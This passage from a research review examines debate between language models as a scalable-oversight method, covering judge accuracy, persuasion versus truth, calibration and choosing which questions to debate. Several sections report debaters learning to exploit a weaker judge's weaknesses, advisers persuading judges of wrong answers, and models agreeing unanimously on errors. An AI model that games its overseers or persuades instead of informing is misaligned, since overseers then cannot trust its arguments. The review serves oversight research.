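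The guarantee also requires that an honest Alice can answer every part of her argument correctly. She must divide it into only a few parts at a time, because the bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of parts. Training has to reach the right equilibrium, and the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a particular debate can still go wrong. If an argument isn't stable, the method may reject a true claim, but a dishonest Alice still has little to gain. The 2026 version of the paper corrects the original main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly. These results are theoretical and don't show that language models trained this way would learn the honest strategy.

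### Debates about a text the judge can't see

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave debaters an advantage by hiding the source text from the judge. Each question was about a science fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens and had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

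| Judge (% correct) | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

The adviser was a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. Researchers call this setup *consultancy*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

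Debate clearly helped, but a model that could read the story itself scored 92.5%. The human judges' mistakes also show that a debater with the right answer still has to argue for it well. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, that debater had chosen its quotations badly.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of different strengths served as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When the judges couldn't see the source article, all except the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with debate than without help. Giving the judge the article worked better still.

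On text-only tasks with no hidden article, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and left Gemma less accurate than when it answered alone. Using three rounds instead of one didn't help. Most of the benefit in Khan's experiment therefore probably came from the debaters passing on facts from the story.

### People and models judging the same debates

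Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the country funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

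Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words with no hidden text. Judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The researchers recruited 507 people online and divided them among five versions of the experiment. They balanced the groups so that about half the people in each began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

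Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but with 92 people choosing between two options, the final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. It also isn't clearly better than the 48.8% for consultancy, since groups of this size could easily differ by nine points by chance. The debate group gained more partly because it started lower. Combining people's answers helped. When the researchers grouped people in threes and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

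The researchers ran one version in which the model judges used their own knowledge. In another, a prompt gave each model a true general belief half the time and a false one the other half, to imitate the mix of beliefs among people. The table shows accuracy before and after the judges read the debate, with an asterisk for significant changes.

| Judge (% correct) | Own knowledge | Assigned beliefs |
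|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

The paper's title overstates these results. Debate significantly helped three of the five models in at least one version, and Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The clearest harm was to a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it used its own knowledge.

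Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack. The models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they started with high scores and had little to learn. Those with assigned beliefs were wrong because the prompt gave them those beliefs. It also instructed them to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason to, so some of their answers may reflect how they handled conflicting instructions. The researchers also suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are more capable than the judge but the judge can still follow them. They call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap in ability directly.

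Starting scores account for a good part of the difference between people and Claude Sonnet 4 when Claude used its own knowledge, though people were also better at correcting their mistakes. According to the published figures, both abandoned 10.5% of their right answers after reading a debate, while people corrected 35% of their wrong answers and Claude corrected 18%. Claude began with almost six times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it had far more right answers to lose. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for a round of debate, a judge with Claude's rates of change would have gained about six points if it had started at 41.3%, as people did.

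### When the judge is another copy

Without outside help, a model has to judge its own debates, as in Liang and colleagues' method, where a third copy picks the answer. Kenton and colleagues tested this case with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and the judge. On text-only tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, it was less accurate after reading the debate than when it answered the question directly. They note that Khan and colleagues also found no benefit in a smaller test of this kind.

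A copy can still learn from other copies that have read something it hasn't. Khan's experiments included debates in which GPT-4 Turbo played both debaters and the judge, and only the debaters could read the story. Such a debate could be useful if a document is too long for the judge to read, but otherwise it is better to show the judge the document.

If all the copies have the same material, the debaters' remaining advantage over the judge is the work they have already done. Like the hint about a number's factors, an argument can save the judge a long search even if it adds no information in the strict sense. Gemini's debaters had this advantage. They reasoned privately before each turn, and software generated four versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive, while the judge answered without writing out any reasoning. The extra work didn't help, perhaps because half of it went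 into defending the wrong answer and the judge was no better at spotting errors than the debaters were at hiding them. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that models have had much less practice at judging debates than at answering questions.

Another 2026 study, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, supports the same conclusion. Carro and colleagues summarise it as finding that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Copies identical to the judge don't meet that condition unless their extra work makes them better at this.

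Irving and colleagues were more hopeful about self-debate. They thought that looking for objections to one's own position is a good way to think, and that strong models might learn to do it without training for debate. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover. The debater who found the lie would still have to convince the judge of it.

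### Do judges reward truth or persuasion?

A judge can only reward what it finds convincing, so training a model to win debates could also teach it to mislead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could judge debates accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception.

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made judges more accurate, because it helped the side with the right answer more. When a single adviser argued without an opponent, the same selection helped advisers with the wrong answer more, and judges became less accurate.

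Kenton and colleagues found a weaker pattern. The right answer was usually easier to defend, but stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy only slightly, and mainly when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge. Both teams also used models trained to be honest, which may have made them bad at lying. A model trained only to win might be much better at it.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at a more realistic version, in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. With a single adviser, the judge was about as likely to be convinced when the adviser was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing a wrong choice but a little worse at accepting a right one. Since the model chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the strongest judge lost about as much accuracy from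 the extra doubt as it gained, and weaker judges lost more than they gained.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Carro and colleagues assigned different beliefs to three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and had them discuss each debate after reading it. A copy that was right but outnumbered gave up its answer 25.8% of the time, while one that was wrong but outnumbered did so 17.7% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant once they controlled for confidence, but it gives no sign that the truth was more persuasive. When the copies had to reach a consensus, the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

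Training experiments have found both benefits and harms. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported that training debaters by self-play made judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. In the first, Wells and colleagues trained debaters by reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the second, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced this kind of exploitation, compared with standard training on feedback from an AI model.

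## Confidence, and choosing which questions to debate

A debater trying to persuade a judge can also estimate its chance of winning. If these estimates became more accurate as the debate went on, debate would be useful even when it left the answer unchanged, because it would help show which answers to trust. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this with ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The models debated six policy motions, with three speeches on each side. After every speech, each model privately stated its probability of winning as a bet from 0 to 100.

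### Both sides expect to win

| Opponent | Average confidence after opening speech (%) | After closing speech (%) | Debates where both sides ended at 75% or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7 |
| An identical copy | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0 |
| An identical copy, each seeing the other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3 |
| An identical copy, told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0 |

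Only one side can win a debate, so if one side has an 80% chance, the other has 20%, and their chances must average 50%. This is true even when each side knows something the other doesn't, such as what it has just said. An average of 83.3% is about 33 points too high, whoever won. The direction of the change in confidence is also wrong. Reading a weak opposing argument should raise a debater's confidence and a strong one should lower it, but across both sides these changes should cancel out.

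Telling the models that their chances were even brought the average opening bet to exactly 50%, though individual models still ranged from 36.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 57.1% (GPT-4o mini). The average later rose and the bets became less spread out, so part of the increase may come from models that started well below 50%.

People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The models' confidence rose less when they were prompted to consider why either side might win, going from 67.0% to 70.1%, but it was still far too high.

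These bets were on who would win debates over motions with no correct answer, so they don't measure how well a model judges its answer to a factual question.

### Confidence in factual answers

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a passage supported a claim, one as a skeptic, one as an advocate and one as a subject expert. Each gave a verdict and a confidence level before and after reading the others' arguments. Confidence was a weak guide to which verdicts were right, improving only from 0.535 to 0.606 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Verdicts given with 90–100% confidence were right about 58% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Those given with 60–70% confidence were right slightly more often (62.9%). The assigned roles may partly explain why confidence tracked accuracy so poorly, since the skeptic and the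 advocate had instructions to lean in opposite directions.

Agreement between debaters is also a poor guide to correctness after a debate, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's calibration figures suggested. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) had seven different models judge whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then after reading one another's verdicts and reasoning. One round raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Before the debate, at least one model disagreed with the group on about two thirds of its wrong decisions, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous.

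Most of this convergence happened without persuasion. When the models reconsidered their verdicts without seeing each other's, unanimity rose about 80% as much as when they could see them. Shu had to drop 309 of the 600 pieces of code because a model's reply contained no readable verdict, and these were mostly the ones the models disagreed about, so the figures describe fairly easy cases. Still, anyone who wants to use disagreement as a warning should record it before the models reconsider the question.

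Debaters' stated probabilities can preserve some of the doubt that is lost when only their votes are counted. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B each gave a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question, and software averaged them. Using questions with known answers, the researchers found a cutoff that the right option's average would exceed about 95% of the time. For a new question, the software keeps every option above the cutoff. If exactly one remains, it gives that answer, and otherwise it passes the question to a person. With a cutoff of 0.1, for example, the software would pass on a question where A averaged 0.82 and B averaged 0.13, even if all three models had chosen A.

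The models ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions on which they first disagreed. The method flagged 81.9% of all 586 cases where the final consensus was wrong. A simple cutoff on the spread of the probabilities worked about as well, but it lacks the statistical guarantee that the right option will usually be among those kept. These results are more encouraging than Ji's, perhaps because the debaters were different models and gave a probability for each option instead of a single confidence score. Both methods need questions with known answers to set the cutoff.

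### Measuring disagreement before a debate

If debate corrects some answers and spoils others, it might help to debate only the questions on which a model is unsure. One measure of this is *vote entropy*, which describes how evenly a set of sampled answers is split. If p is the share of samples giving each answer, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

When five answers split three to two, their entropy is H = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97. When all five agree, H = −1 log₂ 1 = 0. Entropy is highest, at 2.32, when all five differ.

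In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested whether entropy could pick out the questions worth debating. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B each answered 300 multi-step questions from MuSiQue twice, once by a vote of three samples and once by a debate between two copies of the model with a moderator. The table counts the questions that the vote got wrong and the debate got right ("fixed"), and the reverse ("spoiled").

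| The three samples | Llama: questions | Llama: fixed | Llama: spoiled | Ministral: questions | Ministral: fixed | Ministral: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree (H = 0) | 127 | 17 | 18 | 98 | 5 | 8 |
| Two agree (H = 0.92) | 99 | 14 | 17 | 109 | 8 | 16 |
| All differ (H = 1.58) | 74 | 16 | 2 | 93 | 14 | 9 |

Debate did more good than harm only when all three samples differed, which makes sense because a vote then has no majority. Llama scored 45.0% when it debated only those questions, 43.7% when it debated every question and 40.3% when it always voted. Ministral scored 50.7% with selective debate, 47.0% with debate on every question and 49.0% with voting alone. The gains from selective debate over the better of the other two methods are small enough to be luck. Choosing correctly between the vote and the debate on every question would have scored 56.0% with Llama and 58.0%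 with Ministral.

Entropy recovers so little of this potential gain because many useful debates happen where the samples mostly agree. For Llama, 31 of the 47 answers that debate fixed were on questions where at least two samples agreed. The paper's abstract describes all 31 as cases where the vote was unanimous but wrong, but its table shows that only 17 were, which is still more than a third of the 47. On unanimous questions, debate also changed 18 right answers to wrong ones, and no rule based on counting votes can tell these from the 17 it fixed. Taking more samples might expose an occasional minority answer, but it wouldn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

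The paper's title describes the Llama results better than the Ministral results. With Ministral, 14 of the 27 useful debates were on questions where all the samples differed. Debate corrected the answers to 15% of those questions, compared with 5% of the questions where all the samples agreed. Entropy therefore gave some indication of where debate was useful as well as where it was safe.

The perfect chooser's score may also exaggerate how much any real signal could recover. The 17 answers fixed and 18 spoiled on Llama's unanimous questions are close to what random changes might produce. Two separate votes on the same questions would also sometimes disagree, and someone who always knew which vote to believe would score higher than either. Hu and colleagues didn't measure how much of the potential gain came from such chance differences.

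The researchers also asked Llama to criticise its unanimous answers, hoping it would defend the right ones and abandon the wrong ones. It proposed a new answer in all 127 cases, including the 66 where it had been right, so this version of the test can't help choose which questions to debate. Llama may give way to any challenge, or it may have followed the prompt's suggestion, since the prompt required a reason why the answer might be wrong before asking it to write "CHANGE" or "KEEP". Asking for a reason why the answer might be right would have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't try that.

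A model's confidence in its first answer has given results similar to those found with entropy in other work. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), models classified how the parts of an argument relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 classifications and worsened 236. Where the first answer had a low confidence margin, debate improved 54 and worsened 41, while at high margins most of the changes were for the worse. This pattern makes sense, but the difference between 54 and 41 could easily be due to chance.

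Software can also use entropy to decide when to stop a debate. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, end the debate once the entropy of the debaters' answers falls below a threshold. They report that this is an efficient alternative to majority voting, especially on multiple-choice tasks with many debaters. Shu's results suggest that low entropy is only a sign that further rounds won't change much, since the debaters may well have agreed on a wrong answer.

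### Signs of doubt in a single response

Counting votes ignores what the answers say. *DiscoUQ* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty from the content of a disagreement as well as from the number of votes on each side. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, look for signs of doubt in one response, which avoids the cost of repeated sampling. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question step by step, argues for a different answer, and then gives its final choice with confidence scores for both sides.
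2. Software extracts 41 features from the question and the response, such as the number of hedging words ("maybe"), contrast words ("however") and nouns, and how hard the text is to read.
3. A small neural network uses these features to estimate whether the answer can stand. If its score is below 0.7, two debaters and a judge take up the question. Otherwise, the software keeps the answer.

The researchers trained the network on one set of medical questions and one set of questions about images, then tested it on six other sets. The table shows results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. The last three tests use images.

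| Test (% correct) | One answer | iMAD | Debate on every question | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6 (653) | 82.0 (1,300) | 81.9 (4,034) | 77.3 (3,482) |
| MMLU | 86.8 (764) | 89.2 (1,010) | 89.5 (3,348) | 88.2 (3,772) |
| GSM8K | 71.3 (618) | 84.8 (1,025) | 76.4 (3,446) | 74.5 (3,622) |
| OKVQA | 88.3 (1,945) | 90.3 (2,601) | 89.8 (7,803) | 89.2 (11,031) |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5 (2,245) | 81.3 (3,489) | 81.0 (8,796) | 77.6 (14,013) |
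| ScienceQA | 86.0 (1,720) | 90.8 (2,893) | 89.4 (6,777) | 86.2 (9,833) |

iMAD matched or beat full debate on every test except MMLU while using about a third as many tokens. The paper's headline saving of 92% comes from MedQA, where the comparison is with GroupDebate, a much more expensive method that used 16,832 tokens per question. The headline accuracy gain of 13.5 points is over a single answer on GSM8K.

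On GSM8K, debating every question would have corrected 19.1% of the answers and turned another 14.0% from right to wrong. iMAD debated most of the questions that debate would correct (16.2 of the 19.1 points) and skipped most of those it would spoil (11.3 of the 14.0). This selectivity is surprising because the network was trained only on whether first answers were right, not on whether debate would change them. Prompting the model to argue against itself seems important, because replacing that prompt with an ordinary step-by-step one lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Features of the counterargument, including its hedging and contrast words, were also among the most influential.

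The size of the GSM8K gain may be misleading. Gemini scored 71.3% with one answer, which is strangely low given that the much smaller Qwen model in Choi and colleagues' tests scored 87.1%. Problems with answer length or format could explain the low score, and debate might have fixed those problems rather than mistakes in reasoning. The gains on the other tests were between 2.0 and 5.4 points.

iMAD also has a blind spot much like that of vote entropy. On MMLU, it debated questions accounting for 3.4 points of possible improvement and missed 3.5. Fan and colleagues explain that wrong answers to short factual questions often sound fluent and confident, so the text contains few signs of doubt. Where the signs do appear, they needn't reveal a particular mistake to be useful. Voiced uncertainty in reasoning traces seems largely to mark hard questions, and those are often the ones worth a second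 look.

### Combining two debaters' confidence

After a debate, someone still has to decide how much to trust the final answer. Zhu and colleagues trained debaters to give each other better confidence scores, but that doesn't produce a single score for the whole system. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) calculates one from two debaters' answers before and after a single exchange.

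They first adjust each model's confidence to match its accuracy on questions with known answers. A debater then keeps its original answer unless the exchange has raised its confidence by more than a set amount. If the two remaining answers agree and have confidence c₁ and c₂, the combined confidence is

c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)).

With confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, this is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. If the debaters disagree, the software chooses the more confident one and calculates

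c₁(1 − c₂) / (c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)),

which gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

Both formulas assume that the debaters provide independent evidence, but the debaters have read each other's reasoning and may share the same mistakes. The researchers therefore convert the combined probability to log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), multiply it by a discount and convert the result back to a probability. In 118 of 120 settings, the best discount was below 1, and the median was 0.65. In the example, a discount of 0.65 lowers the combined confidence from 0.90 to 0.81 when the debaters agree, barely more than the first debater's confidence alone. When they disagree, it falls from 0.63 to 0.59.

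Across 30 pairs of models and five tests, the discount reduced expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from the probabilities of the words the models wrote, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated it themselves. The discount didn't change any answers. The combined confidence was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than the confidence of a single model or of an ordinary debater.

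This is some evidence that an exchange can help a system judge its answers even when it doesn't improve them. Ordinary debate lowered accuracy scores by 3.3 to 8.2 points on four of the five tests, while the combined method's scores ranged from 0.9 points below the best single model's to 3.4 points above. Combining confidence without the debate gave a worse ranking. But the debate also supplied two extra responses per question, and Elahi and colleagues didn't test whether two more independent answers would have helped as much.

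### Disagreement inside the model

*Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) looks for disagreement before the model has written anything. "Debate" is a metaphor here, since no speakers exchange messages. The researchers give a model a claim followed by "The statement is True or False:". They then compute a leaning towards "True" or "False" from the model's internal state at each of the last few tokens, in every layer except the final one. Each leaning counts as an argument with a strength between −1 (false) and 1 (true).

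The software links the arguments within each layer from left to right, then links the last argument in each layer to the last one in the layer above. Arguments that lean the same way support each other, and those that lean in opposite directions attack each other. If an argument has initial strength s and the arguments leading into it add up to E, its final strength is

tanh(E) + s(1 − tanh|E|).

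Suppose an argument starts at 0.4, leaning towards true, and E is −0.5. Since tanh(0.5) is 0.46, the argument's final strength is −0.46 + 0.4 × 0.54 = −0.25, so it leans towards false. The final strength of the last argument in the highest layer used determines the outcome. This outcome matched the model's actual answer 83.6% to 96.6% of the time on average, depending on the model.

The researchers then trained a classifier to use features of these internal debates to detect hallucinations, defined here as wrong true-or-false answers. Its average score across six datasets was 0.82, on the same scale as Ji's figures. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.65. This suggests that a model's internal states may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its answers, although the comparison favours the classifier because it learned from labelled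 examples. SAPLMA, an older detector that also uses internal states, matched the classifier's score of 0.82.

Disagreement in the middle layers was the strongest sign of a wrong answer. However, the structure of the simulated argument seems to add little to the information present before it began. Variation in the arguments' initial strengths scored 0.77 on its own, while variation after they had supported and attacked one another scored 0.71, and the number of attacks scored 0.58.

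The method needs access to the model's internal states and works only for true-or-false decisions, including open questions rewritten as claims. Chen and colleagues didn't use it to choose questions for debate. That would be a natural next test, especially on questions where every sampled answer is the same, so vote entropy is zero.
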